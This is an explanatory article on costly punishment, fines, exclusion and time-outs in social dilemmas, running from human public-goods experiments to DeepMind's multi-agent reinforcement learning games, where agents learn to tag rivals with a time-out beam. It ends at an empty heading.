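# Costly punishment and time-outs in multi-agent social dilemmas, and whether learning agents use them

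## Social dilemmas, fines, time-outs and learning agents

In a social dilemma, each individual does better by defecting, or serving itself at the group's expense, but everyone does worse if all defect than if everyone cooperates. *Social dilemmas* (1980), a review of the psychological research, lists polluting one's neighbours and using all the energy available among its examples. One remedy is costly punishment, an action that lowers both the target's payoff and the punisher's own. Economists and biologists have long studied it in people. Since 2017 computer scientists have also studied it in artificial agents that learn by trial and error in small simulated worlds, and more recently in agents built on language models, the programs behind chatbots. Punishment in the simulated worlds usually takes one of two forms. A fine subtracts reward directly and leaves the target in the game. A time-out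 removes or freezes the target for a fixed number of steps, during which it cannot earn reward.

In the best-known of these experiments, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) gave a group of apple-collecting agents a time-out beam (*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*). The agents soon stopped firing it, but later in training, once apples had become scarce, they started firing it at their rivals again.

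Many social dilemmas concern a public good, such as a lighthouse, which everyone can use and which one person's use does not diminish. It is hard to get anyone to pay for such a good. Dietz and Ostrom (2002), in *The Drama of the Commons*, contrast this with a common-pool resource, such as a fishery or a pasture. It is also hard to keep people out of these, but whatever one user takes is gone for the others, so the problem is getting users to hold back. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, built a game for each case: Cleanup, where apples grow only if somebody clears waste from the water supply, and Harvest, where apples grow back only if agents leave some unpicked.

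### Four players with twenty tokens each

The public goods game reduces the first of these problems to arithmetic. Four players hold 20 tokens each and decide simultaneously how many to put into a common pot. Every token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to each of the four, whoever put it there. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, write the payoff of a player who contributes g tokens as

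20 − g + 0.4 × (the sum of all four contributions).

Each contributed token therefore costs its owner 0.6 and earns the group 1.6 in total. A player who cares only about money contributes nothing, whatever the others do, but the group earns the most when everyone contributes everything.

Pfattheicher and Keller (2014), in *Towards a Biopsychological Understanding of Costly Punishment*, ran the game with four players who each started with 20 tokens. If all four contribute everything, the pot holds 80 tokens and each player earns 32. If one player keeps everything while the rest contribute, the defector ends with 44 tokens, 20 kept and 24 from the pot, and the other three have 24 each. They then added a second stage, in which players saw what each had contributed and could spend tokens on punishment. Each token spent removed three from the target.

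Punishment deters the defector if it takes away more than the 12 tokens gained by defecting (44 instead of 32). Each token spent on punishment removes three from the defector, so four tokens leave the defector indifferent and anything above four is enough, or five if players spend whole tokens. Smaller offences need less punishment. Each token withheld from the pot gains its owner 0.6 tokens, which 0.2 tokens of punishment cancel.

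| What happens | Fourth player | The other three |
|---|---|---|
| All four contribute | 32 | 32 each |
| Fourth player defects, nobody punishes | 44 | 24 each |
| Fourth player defects, one player spends 5 | 29 | 19 for the punisher, 24 for the other two |
| Fourth player defects, three players spend 2 each | 26 | 22 each |
| Nobody contributes | 20 | 20 each |

In the third row, a lone punisher ends with 19 tokens, fewer than if nobody had contributed, while the two bystanders keep their 24. If the defector contributes in the next round, the punisher and the bystanders benefit equally, though only the punisher has paid. Each of them would therefore rather someone else did the punishing. Benefiting from the cooperation that others' punishment secures, without paying to punish, is called second-order free-riding. A group could punish those who fail to punish, but Ozono, Kamijo and Shimizu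 (2017), in *Punishing second-order free riders before first-order free riders*, point out that this also has a cost, which creates a third-order problem, then a fourth, and so on indefinitely.

Even if cooperators were willing to share the cost of punishment, that would not always be enough. Punishing two defectors would take more than eight tokens, with only two cooperators left to supply them. With three defectors, the lone cooperator would have to spend more than 12 tokens after earning 8. Punishment on these terms is therefore affordable only when cooperation is already common.

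The last round adds a separate difficulty. Contributions have already been made, and there is no later round in which a punished defector could repay the cost of the punishment by contributing more, so a player who cares only about money does not punish. Fehr and Gächter conclude that if every player is of this kind and knows that the others are too, nobody fears punishment in the last round, so nobody contributes in it. Players in the round before then have no future cooperation to protect, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first (game theorists call this backward induction). The theory therefore predicts no contributions and no punishment in any round.

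That prediction assumes players who maximise money, and people often don't. Weber, Weisel and Gächter (2018), in *Dispositional free riders do not free ride on punishment*, first identified participants who would contribute nothing whatever the others gave, then put them into a single round with punishment. Of those who met someone contributing less than themselves, 57% punished. The share was 44% among participants willing to match others' contributions, but the comparison included only 46 people, so the difference may well be chance. Agents that maximise a reward signal are much closer to the players the prediction assumes than these students were, which is one reason to expect problems when punishment is left to them.

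The punishment described so far is peer punishment, which individual members of the group choose and pay for. The rules also let a player spend tokens to punish someone who contributed, which researchers call antisocial punishment. Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023) call it "unjust punishment" in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, and note that many earlier studies excluded it by assuming that agents could punish only defectors.

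### Schelling diagrams and sequential dilemmas

With more than two players, a table of every combination of choices soon becomes unwieldy. The economist Thomas Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, used a simpler graph that plots the payoff to each of two choices against the number of other people who make one of them. For the token game without punishment, as the number of other contributors goes from zero to three, the curve for contributing passes through 8, 16, 24 and 32, and the curve for defecting passes through 20, 28, 36 and 44.

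At any point on the axis of such a diagram, the higher curve shows the better choice for one player, given what the others do. Here defecting always earns 12 tokens more. Both curves rise to the right because everyone gains from other people's contributions. The game is a dilemma because each player earns 32 tokens if everyone cooperates (the right-hand end of the lower curve) but only 20 if everyone defects (the left-hand end of the upper curve). Schelling also marked the smallest coalition that gains by cooperating while everybody else defects. In the token game it has three members, who earn 24 each, while two would earn only 16. A penalty of 15 tokens that always fell on every defector would lower the defecting curve to 5, 13, 21 and 29, below the cooperating curve at every point, but the diagram does not show who would pay for the penalty.

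In the token game a player cooperates or defects in a single move. A fishing crew does so over a whole season, through many small decisions and with a poor view of what other boats are doing. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, therefore defined the sequential social dilemma, which agents play out over many steps in a simulated world, and in which cooperating or defecting is a learned course of behaviour. Their definition was for two players. Hughes and colleagues extended it to any number N. Suppose that ℓ players cooperate and the rest defect, and write R_c(ℓ) for the average payoff of the cooperators and R_d(ℓ) for that of the defectors. The game is a sequential social dilemma if three conditions hold:

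1. R_c(N) > R_d(0). Mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
2. R_c(N) > R_c(0). Mutual cooperation beats being exploited by defectors.
3. Greed, fear or both are present. Greed means that R_d(i) > R_c(i) when the number of cooperators i is large enough, so that exploiting cooperators pays better than joining them. Fear means that the same inequality holds when i is small enough, so that defecting is better than being exploited.

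Read literally, R_c(0) is an average over no players, so the sensible reading is the payoff of a lone cooperator. The token game is not sequential, but it has the same structure. It meets the first condition (32 against 20) and the second (32 against 8), and it has both greed and fear. In this notation, a Schelling diagram plots R_c(ℓ+1) and R_d(ℓ), where ℓ now counts the other players who cooperate and the added 1 is the player making the choice.

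No formula gives these curves for a world of moving agents and regrowing apples, so researchers have to measure them. In Harvest, Hughes and colleagues stopped some agents from picking apples where few were left, which made them cooperators. In Cleanup, they removed some agents' ability to clean, which made them free riders, and gave the others a small share in the group's reward. They then trained both types together and recorded what each earned. In similar diagrams for the same two games, *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports that even exploited cooperators earned more than agents in a group where all defect. In the token game, however, one or two cooperators would have been better off if nobody had contributed.

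These conditions are still in use. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) applies them to language-model agents that must also discover hidden rules of the game. In its version of Harvest, every team eventually exhausted the apples.

### Agents that learn from reward

The experiments from 2017 onwards used reinforcement learning agents. At each step, an agent observes part of its world, takes an action and receives a numerical reward, which is 1 for an apple and usually 0 otherwise. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, or into probabilities of actions. Training adjusts the policy so that the agent earns more reward. An episode is one run of the game, typically 1,000 steps, after which the world resets but the agent keeps what it has learned.

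The agent maximises a discounted sum of rewards. A reward t steps in the future is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Leibo and colleagues used 0.99 in Gathering, a two-player contest for apples. With that factor, an apple 100 steps away is worth 0.37 of an apple now, and one 500 steps away is worth less than a hundredth. Discounting matters for punishment because the punisher loses reward immediately and benefits only later, if the target changes its behaviour. It also matters for defection. Hughes and colleagues call a dilemma intertemporal when defection is the best choice over a short enough horizon, as it is in both Cleanup and Harvest.

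An agent cannot learn the value of an action it never tries, so training includes random actions, called exploration. In Gathering, the share of random actions fell from 100% at the start of training to 10%. Firing the beam was one of eight available actions, so an untrained agent fired on about one step in eight by chance. Frequent firing early in training is therefore not evidence that agents have discovered punishment, and a later decline does not necessarily mean that they have given it up.

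Most of these agents are independent learners, which learn only from their own rewards and treat other agents as part of the environment, like the walls and apples. This takes less computation than modelling every combination of the agents' actions. However, as Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning*, each agent's improvement changes the environment in which the others learn, and independent algorithms do not account for this. Leibo and colleagues deliberately chose independent learners as a form of bounded rationality, in which agents do not reason about one another's learning. Unlike a human player, an independent learner cannot fine a neighbour because it expects her to contribute next time. If its penalties do reform a neighbour, it observes only that apples gradually become easier to find, and it has to connect that change with beams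 it fired many episodes earlier.

### What separates a fine from a time-out

Fines and time-outs differ in what the punisher gives up, what the target loses, and whether the punisher gains from the target's absence.

In the version of Cleanup and Harvest in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an agent loses 1 reward, the value of one apple, each time it fires the beam, even if it misses. An agent hit by the beam is fined 50. Firing Perolat and colleagues' time-out beam doesn't directly reduce the shooter's reward, but the shooter gives up the apples it could have collected while chasing and aiming.

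A fine takes a fixed sum from its target, while a time-out takes whatever the target would have earned while away. In Perolat and colleagues' game, a time-out lasts 25 steps, so an agent that would otherwise pick an apple every five steps loses five apples. A punisher picking at the same rate gives up about half an apple during the three steps it spends aiming. When no apples are left, neither agent loses anything, so a time-out is a severe penalty only while apples are plentiful.

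The largest difference between a fine and a time-out is that a time-out temporarily removes the target from the game. A fined agent keeps picking apples, so the punisher recovers the reward it gave up only if the target changes its behaviour. An agent in time-out leaves the apples it would have picked for others. In a two-player game, the agent that fired gets them all. In a larger group, the benefit spreads and second-order free-riding returns, though an agent that removes a rival from its own patch may keep most of the gain. Leibo and colleagues accordingly counted frequent use of the beam in Gathering as defection. A time-out can leave the agent that fires it better off even if the target learns nothing, and this is equally true when the target had been harvesting with restraint.

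## What experiments with people and evolutionary models had shown before 2017

In 2017, when researchers gave learning agents the ability to punish, they could draw on about three decades of laboratory experiments with people. In most of these, people paid to punish free-riders even though theory predicted they wouldn't, and cooperation rose. It was much less clear whether the groups ended up richer.

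### Paying to punish in the laboratory

In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) compared groups sharing a common-pool resource. Some groups could only talk, some could only fine one another, and some talked once and could then fine one another repeatedly. The same people played together every round, without knowing when the game would end, and could track one another's past behavior. Fehr and Gächter later pointed out that punishing could therefore be self-interested, since a reformed offender would benefit the punisher in later rounds.

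Janssen and colleagues (2010), in *Lab Experiments for the Study of Social-Ecological Systems*, summarise these early experiments. Players who decided alone and anonymously overharvested heavily. Talking face to face helped a great deal, even though players could not enforce promises. Fines raised the gross return from the resource, but the fees and fines together cost more than the extra cooperation brought in. Groups made a net gain only when their members could talk and decide for themselves whether to have fines and how large to make them.

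Fehr and Gächter tried to remove the self-interested reasons for punishing. Their 112 students played the token game for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. Some students, the Partners, stayed in the same group, but the screen shuffled the other members' contributions each round so that nobody could build a reputation. The other students, the Strangers, joined new groups of four every round. A player could assign up to ten points to each other member, and each point took away 10% of the target's earnings from that round. One point cost the punisher 1 token, five cost 9 and ten cost 30.

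| Average contribution, out of 20 tokens | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers, all rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Strangers, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Partners, all rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Partners, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |

Backward induction predicts a zero in every cell of this table, but 82.5% of Partners contributed all 20 tokens in the last round with punishment. Punishment fell most heavily on low contributors. Partners who gave at least 14 tokens less than the average of the others received 6.8 punishment points on average, which reduced their income for the round by about two thirds. Players who gave more than the average received few points, and how far above the average they gave made no systematic difference. When Partners punished somebody who had held tokens back, that person gave more in the next round 89% of the time, by an average of 4.6 tokens.

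In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, contributions jumped in the first round with punishment, before anyone had punished, and dropped as soon as the option was removed. They argued that models of selfish players who learn only from past payoffs cannot explain these changes, because the players must have expected punishment. The independent learners of 2017 resemble the players in those models. A person can read the rules and guess that others will punish free-riding, but these agents have to be hit by the time-out beam many times before they change their behavior.

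In the first round, groups earned about 40% less with punishment than without it. Partners were earning more with punishment by the fourth round, and Strangers only by the ninth, with final gains of about 20% and 10%. In an experiment that Fehr and Gächter published in 2002, players never met the same person twice and played only six rounds with punishment. Contributions rose again, but Sigmund notes in *Punish or perish?* (2007) that average income was usually lower than without punishment.

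Fehr and Gächter suggest that anger leads people to pay to reform strangers by punishing them, even when they will never meet again. They asked 33 other people to imagine giving 16 to a project while two members of their group gave 14 and 18 and the last gave 2. Their anger at the last member averaged 5.7 on a scale from 1 to 7. It averaged 3.8 when the other three contributions, including the respondent's own, were 3, 5 and 7. Answers about an imagined meeting are weaker evidence than actual punishment, but these fit how players directed their punishment. *An Evolutionary Model of Cooperation, Fairness and Altruistic Punishment* (Hetzer and Sornette, 2013) offers a related explanation, in which people punish because they dislike earning less than others.

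### Fines in a foraging game

Janssen and colleagues built a game in which five people moved around a shared 29-by-29 grid in real time, collecting tokens worth two cents each. The later grid worlds for learning agents closely resemble it. Each period began with 210 tokens and lasted four minutes, and how fast tokens grew back depended on how many were left. A group that stripped the grid collected little more than the original 210, whereas a group that kept about half the cells full until shortly before the end could collect around 665. In some periods players could punish at any moment, without the token game's separate stage, by paying one token to take two away from another player. In some they could exchange text messages beforehand.

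The experiment involved 165 people in 33 groups. Each group played three periods with fines, messages or both, and three with neither. Groups that started with neither emptied the grid in about 90 seconds. Letting groups exchange messages added about 92 tokens to their gross harvest, from a baseline of 298. Letting them impose fines added about 4, with a standard error of 22, so fines had no detectable effect on the harvest. Groups that gained the power to fine halfway through the experiment earned less than they had before.

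Janssen and colleagues suggest that the players didn't know what a fine was for. It might have been for harvesting too fast, taking tokens from the wrong place or already having too many. Players who were fined slowed down afterwards if the group could exchange messages, but behaved no differently if it could not. Players without messages retaliated after 13% of fines, and in a survey afterwards they named fear of retaliation as an important reason for not punishing.

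Punishment also seemed to damage agreements. Groups that had been able to send messages and impose fines harvested less once they lost both options, but only if someone had imposed a fine. Janssen and colleagues conclude that punishing erodes cooperation, but the groups that punished may have been those whose agreements were already failing.

The fines were small. The baseline harvest was 298 tokens, or about 60 per player, so a two-token fine took roughly 3% of a player's share. In Fehr and Gächter's game, a single punishment point took 10%, and the worst free-riders among the Partners received almost seven points. Janssen and colleagues therefore showed that small, unexplained fines do little in a foraging game, but not what large ones would do. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Deterrence through punishment can resolve collective risk dilemmas in carbon emission games*, later found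 that high fines deterred free-riders but also discouraged some of the most generous players, and that larger groups needed larger fines.

A shared resource can run out even when everybody obeys the limits on its use. In the mathematical model in *Punishment and inspection for governing the commons in a feedback-evolving game* (Chen and Szolnoki, 2018), inspectors fine anybody who takes more than a permitted share. In one case, the resource grows by at most 30% of its current stock per unit of time, while the permitted shares add up to 50%. The fines make everybody obey the rule, but the resource still runs out.

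### Punishing cooperators, and what punishers earn

The students in Zurich mostly punished people who had contributed little. Herrmann and colleagues (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the token game with 1,120 students in 16 cities and found that this pattern was far from universal. In some cities, including Muscat and Athens, students often punished people who had given as much as they had, or more, which is called antisocial punishment. In some places they punished these people about as harshly as free-riders. There was little antisocial punishment in cities such as Boston and Melbourne, and most earlier research had come from the kinds of places where it is rare.

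Herrmann and colleagues defined antisocial punishment by comparing only the contributions of the punisher and the punished player. They counted a player who gave 2 tokens and punished one who gave 3, even if the rest of the group gave 20. Their measure therefore includes some cases of one low contributor punishing another. When punishment was available, average contributions ranged from 29% to 90% of the endowment across the 16 cities, and were lower where antisocial punishment was more common. In those cities, punishing low contributors also raised their contributions less (a rank correlation of −0.87 across all 16 cities).

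Revenge explains part of the antisocial punishment. Players who had received more punishment in one round did more antisocial punishing in the next, and they would naturally suspect high contributors, who do much of the punishing of free-riders. Antisocial punishment was also more common in countries with a weak rule of law and weak norms against things like tax evasion. A comparison of 16 groups of students can't establish what causes this, but it does show that the same rules can produce very different results depending on who is playing. Punishment can also uphold rules that benefit nobody. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* (2017) gives the example of punishment for breaking norms of sexual purity.

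Other sanctions may reduce the need for fines. Sigmund describes an experiment in which players alternated between a public goods game and a second game where they could help one another. In the second game, they could refuse to help free-riders at no cost. With this option, players paid for less punishment, aimed a larger share of it at free-riders and contributed more.

Dreber, Rand and colleagues (2008), in *Winners don't punish*, tested whether punishing benefits the person who does it. Their 104 participants played in pairs, with a three-in-four chance of another round after each one. A player could cooperate (pay 1 so that the other received 2, or 3 in a second version), defect (gain 1 while the other lost 1) or punish (pay 1 so that the other lost 4). Adding the option to punish raised the share of cooperative moves from 21% to 52% in the first version and from 43% to 60% in the second.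 Average earnings did not change significantly in either.

The players who earned the least tended to punish the most, and in the first version the top five never punished. Successful players usually answered a defection by defecting, which has a better payoff than punishing. Against a defector, a player who also defects earns 0, while one who punishes loses 2 (the 1 paid for the punishment and the 1 taken by the defector). Punishing replaces another move here, so it has an opportunity cost, as firing a time-out beam does but punishing in the token game does not.

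In a pair, however, defecting in reply hurts only the original defector. In a larger group, as *When Punishment Pays* (2013) explains, a player who stops contributing hurts everybody, including cooperators, and may set off further defection. Dreber and colleagues showed that punishment is a poor choice when people have another response that harms only the defector, but their result is much weaker evidence about groups in which they don't.

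Gächter, Renner and Sefton replied later in 2008 that most of these games were too short. *Why punishment is worth it in the end* (Yong, 2008) describes their experiment, in which 207 people played in fixed groups of three for either 10 or 50 rounds. Each token in the pot returned half a token to every member, and each token spent on punishment took three from its target. In the 10-round games, punishment raised contributions by 3.6 tokens, but players earned 4.7 tokens less per round than players without it. In the 50-round games, it raised contributions by 9.6 tokens, and players earned about 3 tokens more per round.

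These figures imply the cost of the punishment itself. If every member of a group of three contributes one more token, each gives up 1 and receives 1.5, a gain of half a token. The extra cooperation was worth about 1.8 tokens per player per round in the short games and 4.8 in the long ones. Subtracting the change in earnings from these gains leaves a cost of about 6.5 tokens for punishing and being punished in the short games and less than 2 in the long ones. Gächter says in Bryner's *Threat of Punishment Works, Study Suggests* that in the long run punishment works as a threat, which people rarely need to carry out.

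People who knew they had 50 rounds ahead contributed more and punished less severely from the start, so they were already doing better in the first ten rounds. Time alone therefore doesn't explain the difference. In the last round, earnings collapsed. Players could also punish only once per round and anonymously, which left little opportunity for feuds. The result is good evidence that the benefits of a credible threat can outweigh its costs over a long interaction, at least among people who can foresee how long it will last.

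### How punishers survive

The experiments don't explain how costly punishment survives evolution. In an evolutionary model, strategies that earn more become more common, because successful individuals have more offspring or others copy them. If punishing lowers the punisher's earnings, it should disappear. Yet *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies* (2006) tested 1,762 adults in 15 populations on five continents and found some willingness to punish in all of them.

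Sigmund separates the problem of how punishment gets started from the problem of how it lasts. A few punishers in a population of defectors have trouble getting started because they must give up payoff to punish almost everybody they meet, while an average defector hardly ever meets a punisher. Once punishers are common, defectors do badly, but punishers can still be displaced by second-order free-riders, who contribute but never punish. As long as nobody defects, the two types earn the same, and the share of second-order free-riders can grow by chance. When an occasional defector appears, only the punishers give up payoff to punish it. Eventually too few punishers are left to deter defectors, who then take over and end the cooperation that the second-order free-riders also depend on.

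Several changes to the model help. In *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010) let individuals signal, at a small loss to themselves, that they are willing to punish, and then punish only if enough others have signalled too. A rare punisher then loses only what it takes to signal. When there are more punishers, the total loss from punishing is also smaller, and they share it. Sigmund describes models in which people may stay out of the joint project. When defectors take over, the project stops being worth joining and most people leave. A small group of cooperators can then do better than those who stayed out, so cooperation and punishment can return.

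Another solution is to pay for punishment in advance. Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues (2010), in *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons*, compared peer punishment with a fund that members pay into before anybody decides whether to contribute. According to Dasgupta and Musolesi, the main advantage of such a fund is that it exposes second-order free-riders even when there are no ordinary free-riders to punish. Under peer punishment, a punisher and a non-punisher behave identically until somebody defects.

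If the four players in the token game each contribute everything and also pay a fee of 2 tokens into a punishment fund, each earns 30 tokens a round. Peer punishers in an equally cooperative group would earn 32, because they pay only when there is somebody to punish. If the fund fines only those who withhold contributions, a member who skips the fee also earns 32, and the fund slowly runs out of money. If it also fines anybody who skips the fee, and by more than 2 tokens, members earn more by paying. Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues found the same trade-off between cost and stability in their model. Pooled punishment did better than peer punishment when second-order free-riders, who contribute but don't pay for punishment, were punished too, and worse when they weren't.

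The fund is a simple sanctioning institution, a set of rules about what to punish, who does it and who pays. People may also come to prefer a group with sanctions after seeing how it performs. In *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions* (Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach, 2006), participants chose in every round between a group with sanctions and one without. About a third chose sanctions at first. By the end almost everybody had moved to the group with sanctions, and contributions there were close to the maximum. Members still imposed the sanctions themselves, so this was peer punishment, but among people who had chosen a group that allowed it.

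### When exclusion pays the excluder

Unlike a fine, exclusion can benefit whoever imposes it because, like a time-out, it leaves more for those who remain. In *The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion*, Sasaki and Uchida (2013) modelled contributors who can give up some of their own payoff to keep free-riders from sharing in the benefits. These excluders could spread from small numbers in a population of free-riders and survive alongside contributors who left the excluding to others.

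A slightly modified token game shows how this works. The pot still grows by a factor of 1.6, but now only the players who haven't been excluded split it equally. Suppose excluding one player costs 2 tokens, and an excluded player keeps whatever it held back.

| Group and response | The player who acts | Other contributors | Each defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three contributors, one defector, no response | 24 | 24 | 44 |
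| One contributor spends 5 on a fine of 15 | 19 | 24 | 29 |
| One contributor spends 2 to exclude the defector | 30 | 32 | 20 |
| One contributor, three defectors, no response | 8 | – | 28 |
| The contributor spends 6 to exclude all three | 26 | – | 20 |

With three contributors the pot grows to 96 tokens, which gives each player 24 if all four share it, or 32 if the defector is excluded. A contributor who pays 2 tokens to exclude the defector gets 8 more from the pot, so it profits immediately, even if the defector never changes. The other contributors gain the same 8 tokens without paying, so each would prefer that someone else paid. But if nobody does, each gets only 24, so a contributor who expects no help should exclude the defector alone.

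The last two rows show how cooperation can start among defectors. A lone contributor among three defectors would normally earn 8 tokens. If it excludes all three, it earns 26, which is more than the 20 that everybody earns in a population of defectors. It still earns more than 20 as long as each exclusion costs less than 4 tokens.

All of this depends on the benefit being something people use up, such as apples or fish. If the pot paid for a lighthouse, the excluder would lose its 2 tokens and get nothing in return.

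As with a time-out, the gain from excluding a player does not depend on what that player has done. Suppose all four players have contributed everything, so that the pot has grown to 128 tokens and each is due 32. A player who now pays 2 tokens to exclude one of the others receives a third of the pot instead of a quarter and ends with about 40.7. In the token game, the excluder loses out later if the victim stops contributing, but in a fishery there are no contributions to lose. Sasaki and Uchida's model omits the temptation to exclude contributors, because its excluders target only free-riders.

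Exclusion is common outside the laboratory. Fehr and Gächter cite an account of the 1984 British miners' strike, during which mining communities expelled strike-breakers from football teams, bands and choirs. They also describe a theoretical result from Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1989) that purely selfish players can sustain cooperation in every round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma except the last if they can ostracise defectors. In Fehr and Gächter's own game, fines cannot sustain cooperation in equilibrium among selfish players.

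In *Cooperation under the threat of expulsion in a public goods experiment*, Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2005) let people in a group see what the others had contributed and vote to expel them. Contributions rose to nearly 100% of what people had, and the groups earned significantly more than groups without the vote. Expulsion took a vote, so no player could remove a rival alone, whereas an agent with a time-out beam can.

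## The time-out beam of 2017: dropped at first, then used against rivals

In 2017, researchers at the AI laboratory DeepMind built two games in which an agent could temporarily remove another by hitting it with a beam, without needing others' agreement. A hit earned the shooter nothing and took no reward from the target, so agents had a reason to fire only if firing left them with more apples. In the two-player game, agents mostly fired more as they trained. In the game with more players, they almost stopped firing, then started again hundreds of episodes later.

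### Two players and a supply that never runs out

In Gathering, an apple returns a fixed number of steps after an agent picks it. The two agents cannot damage the supply by harvesting too fast, so there is no overharvesting to punish, as there would be in a fishery. Each agent can fire a beam straight ahead, and two hits remove the other agent for a set time. Leibo and colleagues describe competition over the apples as the only possible motive for firing.

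The experiment varied how long an apple took to return and how long a removed agent stayed away. Agents trained for 40 million steps in each version of the game, and their rate of firing was measured while both were present. They fired more often where apples were scarcer or time-outs were longer. These differences appeared early in training and mostly lasted. When learning changed the rate of firing, it almost always raised it.

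In Gathering, longer time-outs led to more shooting because they gave the shooter more time alone with the apples. They were also a heavier penalty, which might have been expected to discourage shooting.

Leibo and colleagues then matched agents trained where apples were plentiful, which rarely fired the beam, against agents trained where apples were scarce, which fired it often. Most of the versions that were social dilemmas were prisoner's dilemmas, in which an agent gets more reward by firing whatever the other agent does. Two aggressive agents took turns removing each other, so each had some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one had none.

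Changing the agents also changed how much they fired. Agents with a higher discount factor, which give more weight to future reward, fired more, probably because the extra apples arrive only after the shot. When apples returned faster than one agent could pick them, even these agents did not learn to fire. Agents with larger neural networks also fired more. Hitting a moving opponent is harder to learn than picking apples, which hardly depends on the opponent. Agents that trained on a larger store of past experience fired less, which Leibo and colleagues attribute to extra practice helping agents dodge the beam more than aim it. Agents can therefore fire rarely because they aim poorly or their targets dodge well, and not only because they have nothing to gain.

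### Twelve players and a supply that does

The commons game of Perolat and colleagues has more agents (twelve, where the paper gives a number), and a single hit removes the target for 25 steps. The beam is five squares wide, which also makes agents easier to hit. Perolat and colleagues used a beam instead of the fines used by Janssen and colleagues because they considered it more realistic for a sanction to act inside the game than on the score alone.

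The main difference from Gathering is that agents can destroy the apple supply. An apple grows back only if there are other apples within two squares of the empty spot, and it grows back faster the more of them there are. The last column of this table follows from the one before it, assuming the number of neighbouring apples stays the same.

| Apples near the empty spot | Chance of regrowth per step | Chance of regrowth within 25 steps |
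|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 1 or 2 | 1% | 22% |
| 3 or 4 | 5% | 72% |
| 5 or more | 10% | 93% |

If agents strip a patch completely, it stays bare until the episode ends.

An agent's own reward is a poor measure of the state of such a group, so Perolat and colleagues tracked four group measures. The first, efficiency, is the total harvest. The second, equality, is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, so it equals 1 when all agents collect the same amount and 1/12 when one of twelve collects everything. The third, sustainability, is the average time at which agents collect their apples. A steady harvest through a 1,000-step episode gives about 500, while one that ends at step 500 because the apples have run out gives about 250.

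The last measure, peace, is the average number of agents that are not in time-out. For N agents and an episode of T steps, it is

P = N − (total steps that agents spend in time-out) / T.

Each hit puts its target in time-out for 25 steps, so with T = 1,000, every 40 hits lower peace by 1. Missed shots do not affect peace.

### Three phases of training

The first phase, which Perolat and colleagues call naïvety, lasted until about episode 900. The agents began by wandering at random and picking any apples they came across. They harvested so poorly that apples stayed plentiful, and the group's total harvest was already close to its peak. As training went on, the agents learned to head for places with more apples. They found no benefit in tagging and "quickly learn[ed] not to use it", and peace rose steadily.

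Some of that rise would have happened even if the agents had learned nothing about the beam, because, as in Gathering, they took fewer random actions as training went on. Once only 10% of actions were random, an agent that never chose to fire would still have fired on one step in 80, or about 12 times an episode.

In the second phase, the tragedy, the agents had learned to pick apples so quickly that the stock could not recover. At the worst point, they collected less than half as many per episode as they had when acting at random. In a video from around episode 1,100, the last apple is gone by about step 500, and no more can grow for the rest of the episode.

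The third phase, maturity, began around episode 1,500 and lasted for the rest of training. Agents learned to tag a rival and take the apples it would have taken, first when very few apples were left, then when apples were less scarce, and later when they were fairly abundant. Peace fell steadily, while efficiency and sustainability recovered and ended slightly above where they had started.

The claim that agents learn not to use the time-out beam is therefore accurate for roughly the first 900 episodes on this map, but by the end of training the agents used the beam regularly.

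### When a shot pays for itself

A rough calculation shows why the same agents might drop the beam and later return to it. Suppose two agents share a patch, and walking speed limits each to one apple every five steps, or 0.2 per step. They split the apples equally, picking each one as soon as it appears. One agent spends three steps aiming at the other and hits it, which causes a 25-step time-out. All the numbers except the time-out are illustrative.

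| New apples per step | Harvest per step when sharing | Harvest per step when alone | Gain over 25 steps | Loss from 3 steps of aiming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 or more | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 1.25 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 1.25 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, apples are so plentiful that the shooter is already picking as fast as it can, so it gains nothing from its rival's absence and has wasted three steps. That matches the first phase of the commons game and the versions of Gathering where even far-sighted agents stayed peaceful. In the third row, the shooter gains 1.25 apples and loses 0.15, and would still come out ahead after aiming for 24 steps. In the second row, where apples are only slightly short, it could aim for eight steps without losing apples overall. An agent that learned to tag when apples were extremely scarce would therefore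 still gain from tagging as the apples recovered, up to a point, which fits how tagging spread in the third phase.

The number of competitors matters as much as the number of apples. Suppose m agents share a patch that yields f apples per step, too few to keep them all busy. Each picks f/m per step. After one leaves, each of the others picks f/(m − 1), so over 25 steps the shooter gains 25f/(m(m − 1)). Aiming for k steps loses it kf/m. The shot pays if

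k < 25/(m − 1).

With two agents, an agent can spend almost 25 steps aiming and still benefit. With four agents the limit is eight steps, and with twelve it is two, because bystanders take most of the apples that the target leaves behind.

The formula also helps explain why learning raised beam use in Gathering from early on. Gathering has only two players, and a longer time-out replaces the 25 with a larger number. Discounting reduces the gain. With a discount factor of 0.99, 25 future steps of apples are worth about 22 steps of apples now, but with a factor of 0.9 they are worth only about nine. The calculation leaves out missed shots and return fire, which both make tagging less attractive.

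### Why the apples lasted longer as peace declined

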